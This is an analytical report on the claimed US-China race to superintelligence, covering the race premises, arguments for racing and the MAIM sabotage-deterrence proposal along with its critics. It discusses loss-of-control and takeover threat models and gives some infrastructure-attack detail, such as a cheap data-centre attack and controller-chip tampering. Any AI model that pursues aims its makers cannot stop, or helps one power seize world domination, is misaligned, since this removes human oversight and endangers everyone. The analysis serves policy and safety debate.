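# The race to superintelligence: whether the first state wins, and whether rivals will cripple each other to get there

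## What the race claim says

The race to superintelligence is a supposed contest between states, above all the United States and China, to be the first to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. Many who believe in the contest also believe its winner will dominate everyone else. Nathan Rice described the popular form of this belief in an October 2025 essay, *AI Is Too Big to Fail*, which drew a long discussion on the forum Hacker News. The British blogger Doug Belshaw reproduced the essay's main passages in *Think of this as the early stages of a wartime economy*.

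People who make the race claim believe that AI is the last thing humans will need to invent, and that whoever has it first will collect enormous rewards while the others are still catching up. They expect that China will not hold back, and they think its strengths in energy and robotics favour it in a long contest, so the United States has to win quickly. A government that thinks this way will bend the ordinary rules of capitalism for its AI companies, and Rice calls the result "the early stages of a wartime economy".

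Rice attributes these views to people around President Donald Trump and does not recommend them. He fears that the US economy will implode if AI fails to transform it, and he concedes that the talk of war is only as good as the technology: if progress stops soon, there was never much to fight over. (Spending and industrial figures can test the wartime comparison, and they come later.)

His wording also leaves room for rivals to catch up, which the stronger versions of the claim do not. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a critical essay, says the leading US laboratories and the Trump administration believe that coming first would bring unparalleled American dominance and that coming second would give Beijing control of the world order. A policy that makes sense if the prize is world dominance may be reckless if the prize is a few years of extra profit.

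### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. A single such system could draft a contract, find the fault in a program and plan a laboratory experiment about as well as the professionals who do that work today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a higher threshold, the *most* competent humans. It also mentions that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived, and some of that disagreement is probably about which threshold to use.

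Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outperform the best specialists in fields as different as virology, contract law and weapons design. A chess engine that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it only plays chess.

AGI might turn into superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. If one generation of systems needed a year to design its successor, that successor might need four months to design the next, which might then need only a few weeks. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of this.

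A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it believes the other is trying to reach the goal first. The US and Soviet space programmes of the 1960s are an example. This belief is enough to start a race even if it is wrong. The size of a lead is the number of months by which one side reaches a given capability before the other.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. The term comes from "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site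 of the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage required changes over time. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also says that domination may be much harder to achieve than a credible threat of destruction.

Clear historical examples of a decisive advantage are scarce. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. The same participant then suggested the American atomic monopoly after 1945. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed over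 the loss of a few cities. An advantage is also not decisive in practice if its holder dares not use it, and another participant remarked that a US government facing even odds of world supremacy and its own destruction would probably have declined the gamble.

In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe and provokes a response. If one country builds a missile shield, its rival's deterrent becomes weaker, so the rival builds more missiles.

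A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a *pre-emptive* attack responds to an imminent assault, for example by striking missiles that an enemy is already fuelling for launch. The nearest thing to a pure case of preventive attack is the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal that the United States bomb Moscow while American nuclear supremacy lasted. In *Winning Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern grants that this could in theory have preserved that supremacy, but observes that it was never going to happen.

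### A confusing label

Since September 2026, the US government's official term for artificial intelligence has been "Super Intelligence", which is nearly the same word as "superintelligence". Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would from then on replace "artificial" with "super", as Tom's Guide reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed the White House's executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to the full text of the order in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

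Today's chatbots therefore count as "super intelligence" in Washington, as do much simpler systems. The definition may change. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the president's science adviser must propose a new one by late November 2026, though only Congress can enact it. Until it does, a US official who promises to lead the world in "super intelligence" is promising to lead in AI, which is not evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence.

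### Six premises

The race claim combines several claims about the world, and a person can accept some and reject others. The basic argument for racing consists of five. Another version adds the claim that great powers will sabotage each other's projects.

| Premise | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Developers can build superintelligence within years | Progress stalls, or takes many decades |
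| Decisiveness | The first state to hold it can dominate all others, nuclear-armed ones included | Rivals keep a working deterrent, or catch up before the leader can exploit its position |
| Rivalry | The other side is trying to get there first | The other side's money and plans go mainly to other uses of AI |
| Lead | Effort now can win a lead and keep it | Rivals copy or steal each advance within months |
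| Control | The winner commands what it builds | The system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it (loss of control) |
| Interference | Rivals can see the project coming and will act to stop it | Projects stay hidden, or rivals find an attack too dangerous |

Feasibility "within years" is a stricter condition than it may look. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, which is much later. However, the same article reports that forecast dates have since moved earlier and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

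Mateusz divides the claim differently. One of the theses he separates out is that it would be *good* for the United States to hold a decisive advantage. Models and historical records can't settle this value judgement, but anyone who rejects it has little reason to want an American victory. He also separates whether racing can succeed from whether it beats the alternatives. One side can finish an arms race well ahead of the other and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

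The basic argument requires all five of its premises to be true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five were. An advocate can reply that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on those odds. That reply works only if racing does little harm in the other two-thirds of cases, and some of those cases look very bad. If the premise about control is false, the winner has built something it cannot stop. If the premise about decisiveness is false, Mateusz expects something like the nuclear stand-off, in which two heavily armed powers face each other and neither can prevail.

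The chances also depend on each other. A fast intelligence explosion would make a decisive advantage more plausible, since a lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability. It would also make control of the systems less plausible, because the leader would have less time to check that they do what it wants.

The sharpest tension is that the more decisive first place is, the more reason a state has to sabotage its rival. Suppose that a state expects to lose *D* if its rival comes first, that sabotage would stop the rival's project with probability *s*, and that the state would lose *C* by attempting it, retaliation included. Sabotage is worth trying when *s* × *D* is greater than *C*. If *s* is one in five and *C* is 10, in arbitrary units, the state does better to leave the project alone when *D* is 30, because *s* × *D* is only 6. When *D* is 100, *s* × *D* is 20 and the state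 attacks. If first place decides everything, *D* is enormous, and even an attack that would probably fail and bring heavy losses becomes attractive.

A lead worth *V* to a state that nobody disturbs is worth only (1 − *s*) × *V* to a state whose rival will strike, so the easier interference is, the less a state gains from being ahead. People who hold that first place is decisive and that a lead will last therefore need to explain why the rival would not strike. The rival might not notice in time, or might fear retaliation more than defeat. Mateusz adds that even a state that expects to win the race may be tempted to strike first, to push its chance of losing as close to zero as it can.

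People can create a rivalry by acting as if one already exists. If a government launches a crash programme because it suspects a foreign government has one, it gives that government a reason to start one.

### How the idea reached Washington

Bostrom's book treated superintelligence as a long-range problem. In his review, Miles Brundage quotes its cautious summary of expert opinion, which gave human-level machine intelligence a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. Much of the 2014 reading group's discussion concerned small teams, companies or the AI itself taking over. In the later race claim, a state takes over instead. This changes the argument considerably, because a great power and its rivals already have armies and nuclear arsenals.

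For some years, the subject was discussed mainly by specialists. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn extended the discussion to questions of government, though they still called superintelligence a "speculative prospect". In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, held a meeting on AGI and the great powers. This led to a white paper on coordination, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues. Its contributors worried that race dynamics would lead developers to cut corners on safety, and they saw tariff disputes and signs of a military AI arms race as reasons to coordinate soon.

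US politicians and executives were also talking about an "AI race" with China by then or soon after. In 2020 a House Armed Services Committee report recommended winning it, and in 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned a Senate hearing that regulation could let China move faster. As Mateusz points out, it was at best unclear whether such people meant a contest for world domination or ordinary economic competition.

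The stronger meaning took hold in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays that June. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, later proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure "robust military superiority". Late in the year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

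Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the comparison for the new administration in early 2025, saying the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 Trump had reduced the claim to the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

### Four positions

Advocates of racing, including Aschenbrenner in *The Free World Must Prevail*, argue that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies must keep a healthy lead. Others, including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance and propose a deterrence regime based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing is self-defeating, because the assumptions that make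 superintelligence worth racing for also make war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power more likely. Sceptics hold that nobody has shown the premises to be true. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the idea that superintelligence is feasible, while the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power.

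## The case for getting there first

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading country to dominate militarily, and argues that China could well be that country and that only a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Others have since extended his argument, though they disagree about who should build superintelligence and what the lead should be used for.

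### From research to conquest

Aschenbrenner first argues that once AI can do research, a leading state could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. In an intelligence explosion, AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months. If the same workforce developed weapons, it could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

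He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a gap matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

If a century of progress takes ten years, each year brings a decade of progress at the ordinary rate, and a lead of two or three years would match the technological gap in the Gulf War. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies often win wars with equipment older than that. A short lead would therefore have to be decisive for other reasons, and Aschenbrenner suggests hacking that shuts down an older military, drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader with death,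 and engineered diseases for which only the attacker has a cure. He calls it "plausible" that a lead of months would be enough, and he is much more confident about a lead of years.

He also expects the leader to outproduce everyone else. Robots would build more robots, the economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and factories could make millions of missile interceptors.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest part of the argument. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and missile defences could stop any missiles the enemy still launched. As a hint of what such defences could do, he mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent. But the remaining three missiles could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads. A disarming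 strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, against a rival with good reason to expect it. Aschenbrenner describes ways it might succeed but has no evidence that it would.

The last, political step in the argument is that coups and revolts, which ended past dictatorships, might not end one with superintelligence. The dictator could replace soldiers and police with machines that obey only him, and could screen every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers democracies for their ability to notice and correct their mistakes rather than for their values. He also admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and he infers the danger from their record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs.

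### Spending the lead

A lead also gives a state time, and Aschenbrenner wants the leader to use some of it for safety. He thinks a developer might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A state with a 24-month lead can pause that long and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. It would almost certainly refuse to pause, and so would its rival, while each side's new weapons kept undermining the other's deterrent.

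This is the strongest part of his case because it applies even to people who don't care about American dominance. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence is coming and that making it safe takes time has a reason to want somebody to be well ahead.

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement between both sides to go slowly would collapse, because cheating would bring a much larger advantage than it would have under the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so either would have gained little by secretly building a few hundred more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, then on this view the advantage that motivates the race would also tempt each side to break the agreement.

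In his plan, the United States offers China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that it will win. It promises not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they accept limits on dangerous uses. His precedent is the nuclear order, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. He calls this the only approach "that's been shown to work". But the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads when it and the United States sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An agreement made by two rivals who could destroy each other is weak evidence for what a single dominant power could obtain.

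The plan has two other problems. Each month of its lead that the leader uses for safety makes its victory less certain and weakens its bargaining position. Its promise not to interfere is also hard to believe, since a state that can disarm everyone else can break its word without being punished. A rival that foresees this may prefer to act before it can be disarmed.

### Who should build it

Aschenbrenner wants an American-led alliance of democracies, with the computing clusters on US soil and the companies working closely with the military and the intelligence services. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei relies more on the coalition itself. Its members would secure their supply chains, build quickly and keep advanced chips away from their adversaries. They would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. More and more countries would join,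 until even the adversaries did better by accepting the bargain than by competing.

The physicist Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente". He thinks it goes against America's own security interests. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* says it could lead to the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading laboratories. Their central finding is that the United States has no real lead to protect. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. US agencies can't legally spy on these companies, so an American breakthrough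 may reach China's military before it reaches America's.

They therefore argue that the United States should first delay China's progress, then secure its own laboratories, and only then push on towards superintelligence. Unless those laboratories are secure, faster American research would help China at least as much as it helped the United States.

Security on this scale would be slow and expensive. A special forces operator told the Harrises that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre, which they value at about $2 billion. The site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months. The Harrises say a cheap modification would block the simplest versions of the attack. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the controller chips that monitor servers and keep running even when the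 servers are off. Tampering with these chips gives an attacker a way into the servers. Moving such supply chains to friendly countries would take years, and the Harrises doubt that engineers can retrofit existing data centres to the necessary standard.

The proposal would put a new project under the Department of Energy but leave daily operations to the AI companies, because the officials and experts interviewed for it mostly thought the government would run the project badly. Private investors would pay for developing the AI's capabilities, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

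Ben Zweibelson makes a military version of the argument in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He directs a strategy group at US Space Command but wrote in a personal capacity. He uses "AGI" to mean superintelligence in this report's sense, and he thinks the "Free World" must get it first because no rival could regain military parity afterwards. He wants export controls, sanctions and a government-wide effort. He warns that a lead of three to six months might be too short, but thinks one or two years could be enough. He takes these figures largely from Aschenbrenner, so they are not independent support for Aschenbrenner's argument.

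Zweibelson considers secrecy essential for both the research and the infrastructure behind it. The Harrises also want to protect the research, but they say nobody can hide the project itself because it would use too much electricity, and everyone they asked agreed. Spreading the work over several sites would not help much, since the links between them would be exposed. If they are right, one of Aschenbrenner's objections to a treaty is weaker, because he worries that a signatory could secretly start a crash programme. The Harrises still reject any agreement that depends on trusting Beijing, and would consider only one that technology could verify.

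The Harrises also want the United States to lead so that it can limit the power of whoever controls superintelligence, a purpose Aschenbrenner treats more lightly. A successful project would leave a handful of people in command of enormous power, and the Harrises think the usual American checks and balances would fail. They propose a chain of command modelled partly on the nuclear one, with several people signing off on major decisions. They consider Chinese control the worst case, but an American victory alone would not reassure them.

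### The argument in 2026

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises do not appear to have restated or withdrawn their arguments in 2026. Zweibelson published his that February. The coalition idea also has current supporters. A June analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition should pool its electricity, capital and supply chains. By its estimate, a one-year delay costs a US data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. This argument is about industry and does not depend on superintelligence being possible.

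In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asked what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027. He meant millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His first fear was that the AI systems might have hostile aims of their own. He also feared that an existing power would use them to dominate the world, which is still the premise of the coalition. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. By September Amodei was also calling on the industry to pace its progress, which is compatible with wanting democracies ahead but hard to combine with an all-out race.

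### What they argue and what they assume

None of these authors defends all six premises equally well.

| Premise | What they offer for it | What they leave unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Amodei cites a decade of steady gains from more computing power and training | That the gains will continue, which he says is not certain |
| Decisiveness | Aschenbrenner describes several routes to disarming a nuclear power | That any of them would work well enough to risk using |
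| Rivalry | The Harrises cite China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure | That China is spending it to reach superintelligence |
| Lead | Aschenbrenner expects better American algorithms to be worth a computing cluster ten times larger, if the laboratories keep them secret | That the laboratories can do so in time |
| Control | The Harrises propose containment, independent sign-off and more research | That the time a lead buys will be enough |
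| Interference | Aschenbrenner, the Harrises and Zweibelson all expect rivals to interfere | That the United States can withstand it |

The evidence for feasibility is stronger than when Aschenbrenner wrote. In early 2025, researchers told the Harrises that AI would be able to automate most software engineering within a year. By January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Writing code is only part of building superintelligence, but the researchers' forecast was good, at least for Anthropic.

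The case for getting there first offers less evidence of rivalry than one might expect. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders took AGI seriously, and recommended planning as though they would. That is a reasonable precaution for a defence ministry, but it does not show that a race was under way.

He argued that China could compete because it could make adequate chips and had built about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He still ranked its best AI models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which the Harrises say matched OpenAI's best publicly available model on many important tests. R1's performance supports his warning, but it also makes the two-year lead his safety plan depends on look much less likely.

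Control is the weakest part of the case for getting there first. The Harrises spoke with 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories, who typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent. Twelve people are not a representative sample, and a range that wide mostly shows that nobody knows how likely it is. The Harrises are still optimistic, but they want the United States to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all. Zweibelson is more pessimistic and expects people to stop being able to understand such systems soon after creating them. He begins his article with a fictional war in which American and Chinese systems destroy each other, along with most modern technology, and nobody can tell which side won.

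### A rival that strikes or steals

The plan seems to need China to neither steal the technology nor attack the data centres. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Zweibelson expects such restraint. Aschenbrenner writes that there will be a strong incentive to disable an enemy's clusters before it gains a permanent lead. Zweibelson thinks a nuclear first strike is possible, and notes that Aschenbrenner's proposals leave out the nuclear response a state might consider if its enemy reached superintelligence first.

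Proponents of getting there first want to lock down the laboratories to prevent theft. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Ten months after his prediction, the Harrises reported that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat, but not enough.

To guard against attack, Aschenbrenner relies on the size of America's lead and on the deal he would offer, which is meant partly to dissuade China from a last-ditch strike. But he would make the offer when it became clear that America was going to win, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack.

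Harris and Harris have a better answer. They say sabotage will come whether or not the government starts a project, because private companies are already pursuing superintelligence with weaker defences. China could wait until an American company was nearly finished, steal its model, wreck its data centre and complete the work at home. They therefore want the United States to build far from cities, make attacks traceable so that it can threaten retaliation, and disrupt Chinese projects from the first day. They also point out that an attack can lead to theft, because a developer that loses its one secure site must either stop or move its work somewhere easier to steal from.

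This is a good argument against leaving the companies as they are, but a much weaker one for racing, because an American campaign of sabotage would give China one more reason to respond in kind. The Harrises accept that the contest could escalate to nuclear war, though they think a long exchange of sabotage is more likely. They say that exchange might settle into a new and possibly unstable balance between the powers, an idea they credit to Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal.

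## The case that rivals will sabotage each other's projects

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, set out his version of that balance in *Superintelligence Strategy*. He published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think a government will not bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage its project. They call this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

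Advocates of racing also expect sabotage, but they see it as a danger to overcome, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors see the threat of sabotage as the main thing that could keep the peace.

### Why a state would interfere

A rival that keeps control of a superintelligence can dominate every other state, and one that loses control may endanger everyone, including its own allies. A government therefore doesn't need to know which will happen before it decides to interfere with a rival's project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr quotes proponents of this argument, who compare a superintelligent state to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs, the disputed precedent mentioned earlier.

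Promises would do little to reassure rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia. They worry less about any particular weapon than about how quickly a state with superintelligence could keep inventing new ones.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for the fully autonomous AI research and development that would drive an intelligence explosion. Two countries with similar AI have little reason to attack each other, but a recursion could give one of them a permanent lead.

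The argument holds as long as a government believes that superintelligence might be decisive and that its rival is close to building it, even if superintelligence would not in fact be decisive.

The responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that escalates slowly gives its rival chances to back down and finds out whether the milder measures are enough.

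The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose signatories would be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. MAIM can begin without such an agreement, because each state would be protecting itself. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Jacob Stokes, a former US official, lists sabotage and missile strikes among the options if China is about to reach AGI first.

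### Why it might already deter, and how to keep it stable

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can carry out the threat now because AI projects are vulnerable. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security. The best chips come through fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from making better AI.

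*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM partly as a description of how states will behave anyway, but it also recommends MAIM and proposes ways for governments to make it safer. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they would regard as a threat and how they might respond, and would keep talking as the technology changed. They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Later they would add inspections of data centres and ways to verify where advanced chips are.

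Perverse as it sounds, leaving a country's most valuable industry open to attack follows a similar logic to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which left most American and Soviet cities exposed so that neither side could hope to strike first and survive. The Harrises propose the opposite, locking down American laboratories, which a Chinese planner who believed in MAIM might take as the first step of a bid for dominance.

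### When sabotage is worth it

The simple test given earlier, *s* × *D* > *C*, took it for granted that the rival would come first unless somebody stopped it. A government deciding whether to attack can't be sure of that. Let *q* be the chance that the rival otherwise gains a decisive advantage, *r* the chance that interference prevents it, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, and *C* the expected cost of interfering, including retaliation. Interference is worth trying when

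*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how the test works.

| Option | *q* | *r* | *L* | Benefit (*q* × *r* × *L*) | Cost (*C*) | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike on a nuclear power | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 80 | No |
| Covert interference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 2 | Yes |

Although it is only a third as likely to work, the covert operation is still the better option because the attacker stands to lose so much less. The open strike would not be justified even if the rival were certain to win, since setting *q* to 1 raises the benefit only to 60.

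The example also shows that the attacks states are willing to make may be too weak for MAIM to work as deterrence. We can use the test to predict when a state would interfere, but not whether its rival would stop. Covert interference that works one time in five leaves the rival with 80 percent of its original chance, and a government that thinks first place decides everything would probably accept those odds. An open strike would worry that government more, but such a strike would do the attacker so much harm that the threat is hard to believe.

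In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) give another reason to doubt that the threat would work. A state that halts its own project loses roughly what a successful attack would take from it, so it may as well continue and hope to keep the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money on defence, and might choose less provocative research methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended.

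### If sabotage only delays the rival

An attack might slow a project without ending it. Suppose it lowers the rival's chance of a decisive advantage from *q* to a smaller *q′*. The test then becomes (*q* − *q′*) × *L* > *C*. (An attack that stops the project with probability *r* is a special case, in which *q′* equals *q* × (1 − *r*).)

The value of a delay depends on how far ahead the rival is. If the rival leads by a year and sabotage delays it by two months, it still leads by ten months. Its chance of a decisive advantage might fall only from 50 to 49 percent, a benefit of 1, which doesn't justify even a covert operation costing 2. If it leads by two months, the same delay erases the lead, and its chance might fall from 50 to 20 percent, a benefit of 30. Sabotage that only delays a rival is therefore much more useful to a close second than to a country far behind.

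A state can also sabotage its rival repeatedly. If each operation sets the state back by only 2 and lowers the rival's chance by three percentage points, both states have a reason to keep going. Abecassis has seen this happen in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He has not yet seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even strikes halt development altogether in a game, though he concedes that his sample is small.

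A slower race might still be safer if developers used the extra time to make their systems controllable, but they might equally use it to repair the damage and catch up.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy say they think the analogy between MAIM and MAD is misleading. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable trigger, early warning and near-certain retaliation. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

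Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which aim to disrupt the project before it is finished. They call this pre-emption, although it is closer to preventive attack as defined earlier. The saboteur doesn't have to survive a first strike, and its victim doesn't have to know who was responsible. That deals with the complaint about attribution, but not with the problem of the trigger or the doubts about success, because a saboteur still has to know when to act and be able to do enough damage.

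### No visible red line

A missile launch is a single event, but AI improves gradually, so a government could move towards superintelligence in steps that each seemed too small to justify a war. Abecassis adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a state can't forbid the dangerous skill without forbidding the useful one. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they didn't foresee.

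Hendrycks has suggested a specific red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, but he and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

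This is true, but a blackout is obvious once it happens. When a rival automates a growing share of its research, no single event is as obvious, so a government watching may see the line only after the rival has crossed it.

How bad that would be depends on how fast the recursion runs. Abecassis fears it could be too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if they needed more warning. Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That is probably the better place for it, but states would then be giving up advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits. Under the original proposal, they would give up only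 the most dangerous ways of developing it.

### Poor observability

Even a clear red line is useless if nobody can see when a rival crosses it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge in their MAIM proposal.

The threat of sabotage was meant to persuade states to accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, yet it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. The state could threaten other targets instead, but that would look like blackmail and be more likely to start a war.

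Spying might solve this circular problem. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little reason to watch a rival's AI projects, and the Harrises believe Chinese intelligence is already inside the leading American laboratories. But a state can't learn from stolen plans alone how a new system will affect the balance of power. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. They could have an accurate picture of American research and still misjudge its effect on the balance of power.

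Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the race itself creates this danger, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it does not show that MAIM can work while visibility remains poor.

### Hidden or dispersed projects

Wildeford and Delaney think a project could be put out of a rival's reach if its developers learned to train AI across many small sites or built data centres underground. There may already be too many targets for a conventional attack. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

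Defenders of MAIM reply that computing power is still highly centralised, and that a developer who moved or buried it would lose time in which a rival could catch up. As the Harrises pointed out, a large project's electricity use would also reveal it. For now MAIM's defenders seem to have the stronger argument, at least about hiding. But projects may not stay this exposed, because the more seriously a government takes the threat of sabotage, the more reason it has to disperse its computing power.

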